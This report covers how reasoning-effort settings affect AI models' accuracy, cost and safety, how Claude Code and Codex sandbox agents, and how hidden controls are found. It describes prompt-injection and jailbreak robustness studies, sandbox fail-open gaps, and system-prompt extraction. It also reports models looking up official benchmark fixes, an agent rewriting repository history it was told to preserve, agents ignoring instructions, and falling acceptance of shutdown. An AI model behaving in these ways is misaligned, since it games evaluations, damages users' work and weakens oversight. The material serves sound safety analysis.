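The change in a model's total score is the number of tasks it gains minus the number it loses. When GPT-5.6-Sol's reasoning setting went from `high` to `xhigh`, the model gained five tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73. A rising total can also hide losses. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model Inkling gained 21 questions and lost five between `low` and `medium`, but a leaderboard would show only the net gain of 16.

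Each agent ran each task only once per effort level. In a follow-up with four runs per task, successes turned into failures about as often as chance would predict. The results therefore don't show that higher effort makes particular tasks harder, only that someone who raises the effort can't count on keeping every earlier success.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Researchers call it inverse scaling when more computation lowers accuracy. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to produce this effect. In one, they told a model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. While reasoning, it sometimes reached the simple answer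 and then went back to the irrelevant statements.

The same study gives weaker evidence about DeepSeek R1. When the researchers did not control the length of R1's answers, its longer answers to the same question were less accurate than its shorter ones, with accuracy falling from 70% to 30% on prompts with five distractions. Accuracy did not fall this way when they asked R1 for more reasoning, so R1 may write more because it has already gone wrong. Opus 4's accuracy fell with more reasoning in both experiments, which is better evidence that a higher setting can cause errors.

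In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate at every reasoning length, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

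Training may be able to remove inverse scaling. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found inverse scaling in models that answer questions about sound recordings. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, accuracy rose with longer reasoning. When the training also penalised overthinking, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

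### Tokens, cost and delay

Raising the reasoning setting can greatly increase the number of tokens a model writes on short tasks. On M-GATE's grammar questions, GPT-5.5 wrote about 84 times as many output tokens at high effort as with reasoning off. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote about 790 times as many at its default setting as at its minimal one, and its score rose from 0.19 at minimal to 0.30 at default.

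FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research agents, measured cost and delay on more than 150 web research tasks. Mühlbacher (2026), in *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, reports these results for its four best model families:

| Model | Score, low → high | Cost per task, low → high | Time, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% → 54.8% | $0.31 → $0.46 | 413 s → 375 s |
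| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% → 55.0% | $0.24 → $0.55 | 159 s → 461 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% → 47.9% | $0.05 → $0.14 | 390 s → 631 s |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% → 48.1% | $0.25 → $0.39 | 526 s → 582 s |

Mühlbacher concludes that higher effort can hurt research, because models second-guess good findings and pursue marginal sources. The scores support this only weakly. Two percentage points on 150 tasks is about three tasks, so chance could explain every difference in the score column, including the gain for Opus 4.6. The cost increases are much larger and occur for all four models.

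Sun and colleagues measured spending on unnecessary reasoning effort by looking only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level. For GPT-5.6-Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased. About 44% of the increase came from input tokens, because the agent called the model 28.4 times per task instead of 14.7 and sent the growing history again each time. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. GPT-5.6-Luna cost 4.58 times as much with effort at none as at low, and made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4.

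Study results can also be distorted when models reach their token limit before answering. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models whether functions written in C and C++ contained security flaws. At the default effort, DeepSeek's reasoning models frequently reached the 32,000-token limit before giving a verdict, so the researchers ran them at low effort. Because the study counts a missing verdict as wrong, the models would have been marked wrong whenever they ran out of tokens at the default effort, regardless of how well they could detect flaws.

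The same failure is more serious in a safety monitor, a model that checks other models' inputs or outputs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) asked reasoning models to rate the risk of a message from 0 to 1. With a limit of 16 tokens, the models used all 16 on reasoning and returned nothing, and OpenAI's o3 did so even at low reasoning effort. With 500 tokens, they classified the messages almost perfectly. An operator who sets such a low limit to save money will let every attack through if their software treats an empty reply as "safe".

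### Tool use and obedience to instructions

Anthropic's effort setting also governs how much work an agent does, so lowering it can make a model less likely to follow instructions in the operator's system prompt. FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort with a prompt that told it to reason thoroughly and explained when to search the web. *Caution* (Mühlbacher, 2026) reports that the model made fewer tool calls, checked its findings less and seemingly ignored those instructions. Medium was the lowest level at which it followed them. Mühlbacher noticed this while reading records of the agent's work and gives no failure rate. FutureSearch did not test whether low effort also makes the model less likely to follow safety rules in the system prompt.

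A small test by the company Latitude suggests that effort matters most when an agent can't check its own work. Latitude had Claude Opus 5 try to fix software bugs at five effort levels. When the model could run the tests, it succeeded in all 18 attempts at every level, and `max` cost 1.9 times as much as `low`. Latitude then hid the tests and had the model try to fix one bug 13 times at each level. It succeeded 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8 times, from `low` to `max`.

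In the failed attempts, the model usually diagnosed the bug correctly but then rewrote a second file that it should have left alone, although the prompt told it to change as little as possible. Latitude guesses that higher effort makes the model follow such instructions more closely, which would fit what happened at FutureSearch. The hidden-test condition included only one bug, which is too few to confirm this.

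When an operator can reliably check a model's output, they can start at the lowest reasoning level and raise it only after a failure. Sun and colleagues found that this approach succeeded at least as often as always using the top level, for every model and benchmark they tested.

### Whether higher effort is safer

An operator might pay for the highest reasoning setting because they assume it is the safest. This assumes that a higher setting makes the model reason more, that more reasoning helps it recognise danger, that it uses the extra reasoning as the operator intends, and that the added time and text do no harm of their own.

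Raising the effort setting usually increases reasoning, but a few words from the user can do the same. In *Think harder*, the company Raindrop tested this on three easy maths problems. At low effort, asking Claude Opus 5 to think hard raised its output from 424 tokens to 704, more than the 662 it produced at high effort without the request. Most of the added text was in the visible answer, since reasoning tokens rose only from 42 to 54. The same request raised GPT-5.6-Sol's reasoning at low effort from 60 tokens to 114, compared with 113 at high effort. Raindrop did not measure whether the answers improved, but its results mean that an operator can't infer the amount of reasoning from the effort level alone.

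### Attacks and harmful requests

The best evidence that reasoning makes models safer comes from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is processing, such as a web page. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini against several kinds of attack in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). The share of successful attacks often fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer, but there were important exceptions.

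*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on 12 open-weight models, with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the injected instructions at the smallest budget and 75% at the largest. Its success rate at keeping a secret in its prompt also rose, from about 60% to 80%. Wu and colleagues had told the models to disregard instructions in the data, and they attribute the improvement to the models having more room to apply that rule.

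More reasoning made little difference when users asked outright for something harmful. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of such requests at every reasoning budget. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) offer an explanation in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They trained a simple classifier on four open-weight models' activations at the first token of reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with 76–88% balanced accuracy, before the model had written any visible argument.

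Ri and colleagues also compared the models with thinking on and off, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts and 32 answers per prompt in each setting. The usual outcome stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts. Where it changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with thinking on, so they refused fewer harmless requests but complied with more harmful ones. gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more requests of both kinds.

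Liu and Gao found a similar trade-off in their security reviews. DeepSeek's flash model found 45% of the vulnerable functions without reasoning and 78% with it, but with reasoning it recognised only 36% of the repaired functions as safe. Reasoning made the model more likely to flag code as vulnerable, but no better at telling flawed code from fixed code. A test that counted only missed flaws would have shown a large improvement.

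Effort can matter far more when the model has to work out that a request is harmful. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, used material in which no single passage stated the harmful aim. The table gives the share of responses that did not fulfil it:

| Model and length of surrounding text | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, no added text | 72% | 91% | 92% |
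| gpt-oss-120b, 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-20b, 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |

gpt-oss-20b pieced the request together without recognising the harm in 72.7% of its responses at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. The effort comparison covers only harmful material, so a general tendency to refuse more, like the one Ri and colleagues saw in this model, could account for part of the improvement. The results are still compatible, because the model has largely settled on its response to an openly harmful request before it reasons, but needs to reason to find harm that emerges only from combining several passages.

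### Honesty and choice of strategy

Reasoning seems to make models more honest in at least one experiment. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) gave models choices in which honesty had a downside. Models from several families chose the honest option significantly more often when they had to reason before answering. The study compared reasoning with no reasoning, so it does not show that models are more honest at high effort than at medium.

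Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being unplugged. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For OpenAI's o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at 71–72%. These multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model would do. Most of the study's other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends.

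Higher effort can also change how an agent reaches its goal. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro left the official repair in each project's history, where an agent could find it. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6-Sol read that repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at `xhigh`. When the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, the model still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low and 68.2% at `xhigh`. Its success rate at `xhigh` fell from 77.3% in the original version to 59.1% in the restricted one. An operator who chose `xhigh` for better engineering would partly have been getting a model that looked for the answer more often.

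More checking did not always prevent damage. In one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. At maximum effort it checked its work more often, but it rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit it was supposed to preserve. The run at a lower effort level passed.

High reasoning effort made GPT-5-mini more cautious in a game of social deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had the model play an impostor who tries to eliminate the other players without being caught. At high effort it won 5 of 24 matches (21%), compared with 58% at the original setting. It kept delaying its attacks until there were no witnesses, which gave the other players time to finish their missions. Counting only attacks would make the high-effort player look safer, even though it was paying more attention to concealment.

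### Harm from delay and visible reasoning

Raising a model's reasoning effort can be dangerous when its surroundings change while it decides what to do. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight models steer an agent through simulated city streets while pedestrians and vehicles kept moving. On the most crowded versions of the study's 36 routes, raising effort above the provider's default increased collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per attempt. The agents reached their destinations about as often, 94.8% of the time compared with 94.1% at the default.

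Collisions during the agents' own movements fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9, but collisions while they were deciding rose from 34.3 to 56.1. For Anthropic's Fable model, going from medium to the higher level produced slightly better moves, raising progress per decision from 1.69 to 1.88 metres. It also increased the response time from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds, which left the agent standing in traffic for much longer.

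Long reasoning is also a liability if an attacker can read it. Suppose each token has at least a probability p of revealing a secret or repeating a forbidden instruction. The probability that this happens somewhere in L tokens is then

P ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p is one in 10,000, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues found the same trend when they checked the reasoning text instead of the final answer. The share of reasoning free of injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The practical risk depends on the attack. A secret in the reasoning is exposed only if someone can read that text, but hiding the reasoning offers less protection if the model can call tools while it thinks.

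### Applying a safety result at another setting

Since the effect of effort varies this much, a safety result describes the model at the level where someone tested it. Let fₑ be the rate of unsafe responses at effort level e, and wₑ the share of a product's requests that run at that level. The product's overall rate is

F = Σₑ wₑ fₑ

A test at one effort level measures a model's behaviour only at that level. On Fu and colleagues' longest texts, gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe responses 37% of the time at high effort, 60% at medium and 88% at low. If a developer tested it at high but then ran half of such requests at medium and half at low, perhaps to save money, the unsafe response rate on those requests would be 74%, twice what the test measured. A product's overall rate would depend on how often its users send material of this kind.

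The rest of the configuration, including the system prompt, also matters. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the document describing the model's abilities and safety tests, that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Anthropic also found an improvement on claude.ai for Claude Mythos 5.1. A company that builds on the API and writes its own prompt can't assume that the model will handle harmful requests as well as it does on claude.ai.

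Scores can be published with the wrong reasoning level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally said that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at `max`. Anthropic corrected the level to `high` two days later. Vending-Bench measures ability, but the same mistake in a safety table could lead a developer to choose a setting that nobody had tested.

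Gema and colleagues recommend testing safety across the full range of reasoning lengths. Testing only the lowest and highest levels takes fewer runs, but it is reliable only if results at the levels between them fall between the two. GPT-5.5 didn't follow that pattern on the legal tasks, where it did better at high than at medium or `xhigh`. A developer who can test only one level can lock the product to it and repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the token limit changes. Users can still change the amount of reasoning through their wording, so the tests need to include requests to think hard and requests to be brief.

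## Settings that isolate an AI agent

An isolation setting limits which files, networks, tools or stored context an AI agent can access. It matters most for agents that run commands, because a wrong command can delete a folder or send a password to a stranger. In coding tools, "isolation" can refer to several arrangements, some of which limit damage much better than others.

### Kinds of isolation

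File limits determine which folders an agent's commands can read or change, and network limits determine which sites they can connect to. Software that applies such limits to a running program is called a sandbox. Anthropic argues that an agent needs both kinds of limit. Without network limits, an agent manipulated by a prompt injection can send out any secret it can read, and without file limits, it can alter the system to regain network access.

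An approval setting makes the harness pause before an action and ask a person, or sometimes another model, whether to go ahead. Approval itself does not limit what the action can reach once it runs.

Claude Code can start a session in a Git worktree, a second folder with its own copy of the project's files, so that agents don't overwrite each other's code. An agent that the main agent starts can also get a worktree if its definition includes the line `isolation: worktree`. An agent in a worktree can still run commands that reach the rest of the computer unless it is also sandboxed. Worktrees of one project also share its settings and stored memory, according to Anthropic's release notes.

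A separate context leaves out material from extensions and earlier sessions. Claude Code's `--bare` option, added in March 2026 for scripted runs, turns off automatic memory and skips plugins, skills and hooks (scripts that the harness runs at set points). This makes runs easier to repeat but not necessarily safer, since some organisations use hooks to log or block actions.

### What enforces a limit

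The operating system enforces the strongest of these limits on a user's own machine. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Both restrict the running process, so the limit applies to any command the model chooses, including an approved one that does more than its name suggests.

The harness enforces permission rules, such as one that requires approval before any `git push`. It checks the text of a command against these rules before the command runs, so it has little control over what the command does once it is running. Permission rules cover more tools than Anthropic's sandbox, which applies only to shell commands. Claude's built-in file tools, hooks and local servers that supply extra tools all run outside the sandbox.

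An operator can put all of these behind one boundary by running all of Claude Code inside a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* ranks a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation because it has its own operating-system kernel. The document also advises against relying on the command sandbox alone for fully unattended runs.

The weakest limits exist only as instructions, because a model has to interpret them and apply them at the right moment. For example, a user might tell an agent "don't push", meaning it should not send its changes to the shared repository. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic fixed a bug in which this mode did not enforce such limits when the action was otherwise allowed.

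Many products enforce limits through both the operating system and the harness. With Claude Code, for example, the operating system blocks direct network access, and Claude Code runs a proxy that controls which hostnames a command can contact. The harness also starts the sandbox, so even the limits that the operating system enforces depend on a harness setting.

### Defaults and what users can change

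The table compares the two tools when they run on a user's own machine. The Codex column follows OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood in May 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Command sandbox | Off until someone enables it | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project folder, a temporary folder and any added folders | Project folder and temporary folders |
| Network in the sandbox | No sites approved in advance | Off |
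| If a command needs more access | Claude may retry it outside the sandbox | Codex asks for approval |
| Windows without a Linux layer | No sandbox | Separate Windows sandbox |

Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, and Anthropic leaves the operator to list which files to protect. Both tools block sandboxed commands from changing the agent's own configuration. Anthropic's reason is that a command able to edit the configuration files could grant itself more permissions.

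Users can loosen or tighten most of this. In Claude Code they can add folders and sites, exempt particular commands, or turn off the retry outside the sandbox. If they leave the retry on, what happens next depends on the permission mode. In manual mode the user gets a prompt, in auto mode a classifier decides, and in the mode that bypasses permissions the command runs without approval. A rule that approves the command also approves the retry, which the user may not have intended when writing the rule.

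Users of OpenAI's Codex choose between read-only access, write access within the workspace, and full access. By default, Codex searches a stored index of web pages, which reduces its exposure to instructions hidden in live pages. Switching to full access also changes the web search default to live results.

An update can change the default, as it can for effort. Before version 2.1.324, Claude Code ran sandboxed commands without asking unless the user had chosen otherwise. Since then, according to Anthropic, these commands go through the normal permission process by default. The change made Claude Code more cautious, but a scheduled job that relied on the old default could stall at a permission prompt.

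### What administrators can lock

Claude Code administrators can force the sandbox on through managed settings, and developers can't override a managed on/off value. Lists are harder to control because Claude Code merges them. If Aᵢ is the set of sites allowed in settings file i and Dᵢ the set denied there, then

sites approved in advance = (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ …) \ (D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ …)

If an administrator allows one site and a developer adds another, commands can reach both. To limit commands to the sites the administrator allows, the administrator must also set `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which discards everyone else's additions. A similar lock covers readable folders. Effort caps need no such lock because the lowest one applies.

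Anthropic offers no such lock for the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. But once an administrator disables the retry, Claude Code ignores exemptions stored in a project's files, so a downloaded project can't exempt commands from the sandbox. Developers' personal exemptions still apply.

Administrators also have to follow the release notes, because an update can change what a lock covers. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code treats mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside it. Mods that Claude writes now turn on without a permission prompt in auto and bypass modes, even where an administrator has locked the list of sites or disabled the retry.

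Codex administrators can list the sandbox modes and approval policies they permit in a file called `requirements.toml`. On business plans, OpenAI can deliver these requirements from its servers to the command-line tool, the app and the editor extension. OpenAI's *Permissions* says that once an administrator lists the allowed permission profiles, Codex denies every profile left off the list, including the built-in ones, so forgetting an entry blocks some work but grants no extra access.

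### What the tools record

Both tools can display the limits on the current session. Claude Code's `/sandbox` panel lists the resolved settings, and Codex's `/status` command lists the folders in the workspace. When a model reviews Codex's approval requests, the app shows whether the model approved or denied each one, sometimes with a risk level.

In February 2026, Anthropic added a hook called `ConfigChange`, which runs when a configuration file changes during a session. An organisation can use it to log or block changes, but has to write the script itself. Such a log would miss a sandbox that fails to start, because the failure doesn't change the settings file, which still contains `"enabled": true`.

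Another setting, `ignoreViolations`, reduces clutter by hiding reports of blocked actions that the operator expects. The sandbox still blocks those actions, but if the operator makes the filter too broad, they may not learn that an agent keeps trying to reach a forbidden file.

### When the sandbox can't start

Suppose an operator schedules Claude Code to update a project every night on a Linux server. They enable the sandbox so commands can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, but nobody has installed bubblewrap on the server.

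If the sandbox is unavailable, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, which engineers call failing open. A faulty clean-up script can then delete files anywhere the operator's account has access, even though the settings file still shows the sandbox as enabled. If the operator sets `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true, Claude Code instead exits with an error at startup and runs none of the commands, which is called failing closed.

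Until March 2026, Claude Code did not tell users when missing components made it run without its sandbox. The release notes mirrored in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.78* list a security fix for this "silent sandbox disable" and say that a visible warning now appears at startup. Anthropic added the `failIfUnavailable` setting on March 25. Anthropic's mid-2026 guide, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, still mentioned the warning, but a later guide describes the same fallback without mentioning a warning. Operators shouldn't count on seeing one, and nobody would be there to read it during a nightly job.

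The name "strict sandbox mode" could mislead the operator in this example. The option prevents Claude from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox, but only while the sandbox is running. Without `failIfUnavailable`, commands on a server that lacks bubblewrap still run unprotected, even with strict mode on.

Some sandbox failures don't stop the session even when `failIfUnavailable` is on. If the sandbox passes the startup check but then fails to initialise, the session continues and Claude Code refuses each sandboxed command, so none runs unprotected. Sessions hosted by Anthropic can start despite a failure, with a warning, and don't enforce the operator's own file and network rules.

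Failing open lets people keep working when the sandbox is unavailable. Claude Code has no sandbox on ordinary Windows, so a company that applied `failIfUnavailable` to every machine would lock its Windows users out. Anthropic suggests sending the setting only to macOS and Linux machines, or moving Windows users into a Linux layer or a container. That is reasonable for a company with several operating systems, but the secure behaviour then depends on an administrator knowing about a second setting.

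OpenAI warns that Codex's Linux sandbox may not work inside a container that blocks the system operations it needs. In that case, it advises operators to use the container for isolation and explicitly start Codex with full access, without its own sandbox. The advice does not cover whether Codex stops or continues if the sandbox is left on and can't start, so operators should test this before relying on it. The command `codex sandbox linux` runs a program under the sandbox for such tests.

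Claude Code users can run a similar check by asking Claude to create a file in their home directory. If the file appears even though that directory isn't on the list of writable folders, the command ran without protection.

Failing open or closed is a property of each control, and one product can contain both:

| Control | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's command sandbox, by default | A component is missing | Commands run unprotected |
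| Claude Code's block on file edits outside the project | It can't read the managed permissions | The block turns on |
| Claude Code's masking of a secret within a file, by default | The search pattern finds nothing | On Linux, commands can read the real file |
| Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime | The default settings file is missing | It starts with the network blocked |
| Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime | The settings file is invalid | It refuses to start |
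| Codex's automatic approval review | The review fails or times out | The action does not run |

Without a settings file, the runtime is safe but can confuse its operator, because it starts normally under limits nobody chose. Anthropic warns users that a clean start does not prove their settings loaded.

### Hidden effort and hidden isolation

A hidden change to effort mostly affects the quality and cost of an agent's work, while a hidden change to isolation affects how much damage a mistake can do. If someone lowers the effort of the nightly job without notice, the operator may get a worse update, but can review and reject it the next morning. If the sandbox is missing, a wrong command can delete files unrelated to the project, and the operator may have no copy of them.

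The two settings are harder to separate when higher effort makes an agent take more actions. Each action adds to the risk of at least one harmful action, just as each token of visible reasoning adds to the risk of a leak. In Sun and colleagues' software repairs, higher effort raised GPT-5.6-Sol's calls per task from about 15 to about 28. If each call leads to one action, and one action in 1,000 is harmful, independently of the others, the probability of harm per task rises from about 1.5% to 2.8%. Higher effort may also make each action more careful, but the risk per action would have to fall by nearly half to offset the additional actions.

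Effort therefore affects both quality and the chance of harm. With a working sandbox, it doesn't change the most harm that sandboxed commands can do, because all 28 actions face the same limits as the first 15. It makes sense for an operator to confirm that the sandbox is running before raising the effort of an unattended agent.

The distinction is weaker when the limits depend on approval. An agent that takes more actions may ask for more exceptions, and each one that a person or classifier grants expands what the agent can do. The distinction is weaker still when the limit is only an instruction. FutureSearch saw Claude Opus 4.6 seemingly ignore parts of its system prompt at low effort. If only an instruction stops an agent from pushing to the shared repository, a hidden cut in effort could remove that protection.

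The risks from these two settings can also compound. GPT-5.6-Sol tried to look up answers online far more often at `xhigh` than at low effort, even with its network access restricted. If such a restriction failed and let traffic through, the model would make many more real connections at `xhigh`.

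## How undocumented controls are discovered

Providers document many of the settings described so far. Users have discovered others by questioning models, testing their behaviour, reading recovered prompts and software, and recording network traffic. A result E supports the existence of a hidden control only if it would be less likely without one, so what matters is the ratio

P(E | the control exists) / P(E | it does not exist)

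If the ratio is near 1, the result provides almost no evidence. Even a very high ratio shows only that a control exists, but people often take it as proof that the control was switched on for them.

### Asking the model

In 2026, developers disagreed about whether two tags, `thinking_mode` and `reasoning_effort`, were real controls on how Claude reasons or plausible parameters Claude had made up when people asked about its configuration. AI Productivity's *Claude's thinking_mode and reasoning_effort API Tags Confirmed Real* says they are real, but its evidence is one unnamed developer's report that the tags worked on an enterprise subscription and appeared in API responses. The article doesn't show any requests or responses, or compare results with and without the tags.

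Both explanations are plausible. Anthropic's server writes the thinking configuration into the prompt, so Claude could have been repeating text it had received. But xAI and other companies document a parameter called `reasoning_effort`, so Claude could have learned the name in training. Anthropic's own documented parameter for effort is `output_config.effort`.

To find out whether the high-effort tag is a special control, a developer would need to compare it with an ordinary sentence that means the same thing and with an invented tag such as `mental_exertion`. If all three lengthen the model's reasoning about equally, the tag is probably not a special control. Testing the tag alone would not be enough, because Raindrop's tests showed that a plain request to think hard can lengthen reasoning, and the model may be reading the tag as such a request.

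Models also predict their own behaviour poorly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how they would act in nine evaluations, for instance how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the predictions with what the models did. The correlation was only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the models seemed to be describing AI assistants in general rather than themselves. The study did not cover settings, which a model can sometimes read in its prompt, so it only indirectly suggests that models' reports about their settings may be unreliable.

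A model's account of its instructions can be detailed and still wrong. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked a service sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash to quote any instructions it had received. Its reasoning listed "You are a large language model, trained by Google", but its replies named DeepSeek. Parikh treats the reasoning as weak evidence because models invent instructions. In one of its published system prompts, Anthropic tells Claude that it has no access to documentation and that product details may have changed. Asking the model is still an easy way to get a name to search for elsewhere.

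### Behavioural probes

A behavioural probe tests whether a model does something it could do only with information or instructions the user didn't send. Asking for the current date works well, because a model can't learn it from training and is unlikely to guess the exact day.

On August 15, 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API without supplying one, and the model answered correctly (*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, 2025). He then added a system prompt telling it to speak French, and it gave the same date in French. GPT-5 was therefore receiving information that Willison had not sent, and his system prompt did not remove it. The test could not show what else GPT-5 received.

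Parikh repeated the date test in October 2026. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 gave the correct date both times, while GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models could not. All of them were billed for 11 input tokens, so the older models received the date at no extra charge. Parikh suggests that it came from unbilled prompt text or through another channel, such as data attached by the server. These requests went through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers and could have added text itself. But Willison's test used OpenAI's API directly, so OpenRouter is an unlikely source of the date for GPT-5.

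Bills can reveal added text even when the model doesn't mention it. A one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7, a gap too large to be explained by differences in how the models divide text into tokens. The surplus stayed at 1,235 tokens whatever Parikh sent, and from the second call on, 1,152 input tokens came from the cache. Grok was evidently receiving the same long block of text before every message, though Parikh could not see what it contained.

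Probes are better at detecting a difference than at identifying its cause. One provider's version of Kimi K2.5 answered without reasoning, while other providers' versions reasoned on every call. Its answers also resembled those of the older Kimi K2. When Parikh turned reasoning off at the other providers, three returned usable answers, and those resembled Kimi K2's too. The first provider could have been serving Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off, or Kimi K2 under the newer name. Parikh thinks it is more likely that reasoning was off, but this statistical test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

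Developers can also probe for a control by sending different values and seeing which ones cause an error. LLM-Rosetta's *Provider Reasoning Behavior* records such tests from June 2026 on providers' effort settings. An error is good evidence that the server checks the parameter, but an accepted value may have no effect. For example, Gemini 3 accepts the old thinking budget but ignores it.

### Recovered prompts and the "juice" number

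Tommy Hughes recovered prompt text from GPT-5 that lends some support to Ronacher's suspicion that OpenAI's closed models read an effort value called "juice". The text, which Willison published, contained the date, a default "oververbosity" of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the line "Juice: 64".

Willison could not confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate, because similar wording had previously leaked from ChatGPT. When Willison asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity", the model put it at about 3 out of 10. The question had not included the number, so the match with the text adds some support, although a model asked to describe a concise style might well choose 3 anyway.

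Interface code provided separate evidence of a numerical scale. On August 29, 2025, Tibor Blaho reported a hidden menu in ChatGPT's web app that attached a number to each level of thinking. TestingCatalog identified these numbers as "juice". OpenAI later released a visible menu, and ITdaily's *OpenAI Gives Users more Control over GPT-5-Thinking Model* repeated BleepingComputer's values. The plans in the table come from BGR's *GPT-5's Thinking Speed Update Lets You Decide How Long ChatGPT Should Reason*.

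| Thinking level | Subscription | Number in the August web code | Number reported at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Pro | 5 | 5 |
| Standard | Plus, Business, Pro | 18 | 18 |
| Extended | Plus, Business, Pro | 48 | 64 |
| Heavy ("Max" in August) | Pro | 200 | 200 |

OpenAI may have raised the number for Extended before release, or one of the reports may be wrong. Either way, the web code is strong evidence against the idea that GPT-5 generated a numerical effort scale without any basis, though it doesn't show how the server used the numbers. The reports contain no evidence that 200 juice produces eleven times as much reasoning as 18.

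The hidden menu also shows that a control can exist in code without being available to users. Its code had reached people's browsers, but they couldn't see the menu, and OpenAI could have dropped it before release.

### The Claude Code source leak

Software on a user's own computer gives stronger evidence because anyone with the file can check claims about it. The largest such disclosure came on March 31, 2026, when security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that Anthropic had published Claude Code's source code.

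Companies often minify a program before publishing it, which removes comments and replaces meaningful names with short ones. A source map links the minified program back to the original code so engineers can trace errors. Anthropic included one in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, a public registry of software packages. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the map exposed about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines of code.

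Accounts of the leak differ on some details. InfoQ reports that the map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, while Aras's *Notes from Reading Claude Code's Leaked Source* says the code was embedded in the map itself, a 57 MB file. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to March 30, a day before Shou's discovery. Developers copied the code to GitHub within hours, and Anthropic removed the version from npm. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* blamed human error in packaging and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. The leak did not include Claude's weights or the software on Anthropic's servers.

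Anyone could already read much of the code in minified form. *How Claude Code actually works* reconstructs an earlier version, 2.1.81, from the compiled program and lists many of its flags. The source map revealed the original names, the engineers' comments, and code that Anthropic had left out of the public program.

### Staff builds, public builds and remote flags

*How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* explains how Anthropic builds separate staff and public versions of Claude Code from the same source. In many places, the source checks whether `USER_TYPE` equals `ant`, the label for Anthropic staff. For a public build, Anthropic sets the value to `external`, and the build tool deletes every block that could run only for staff. Other build-time switches remove unfinished features in the same way. The source map came from the original files, so readers could see these blocks even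 though the public build left them out.

Code that remains in a public build can depend on remote flags. Claude Code gets these from GrowthBook, a service for feature flags and experiments. Aras reports that Claude Code sends GrowthBook details including the user's account, organisation, subscription type and email address, so two people with the same version can get different behaviour. To avoid delays, Claude Code often uses a stored flag value that may be out of date. Some features also check how the user signed in or which subscription they have.

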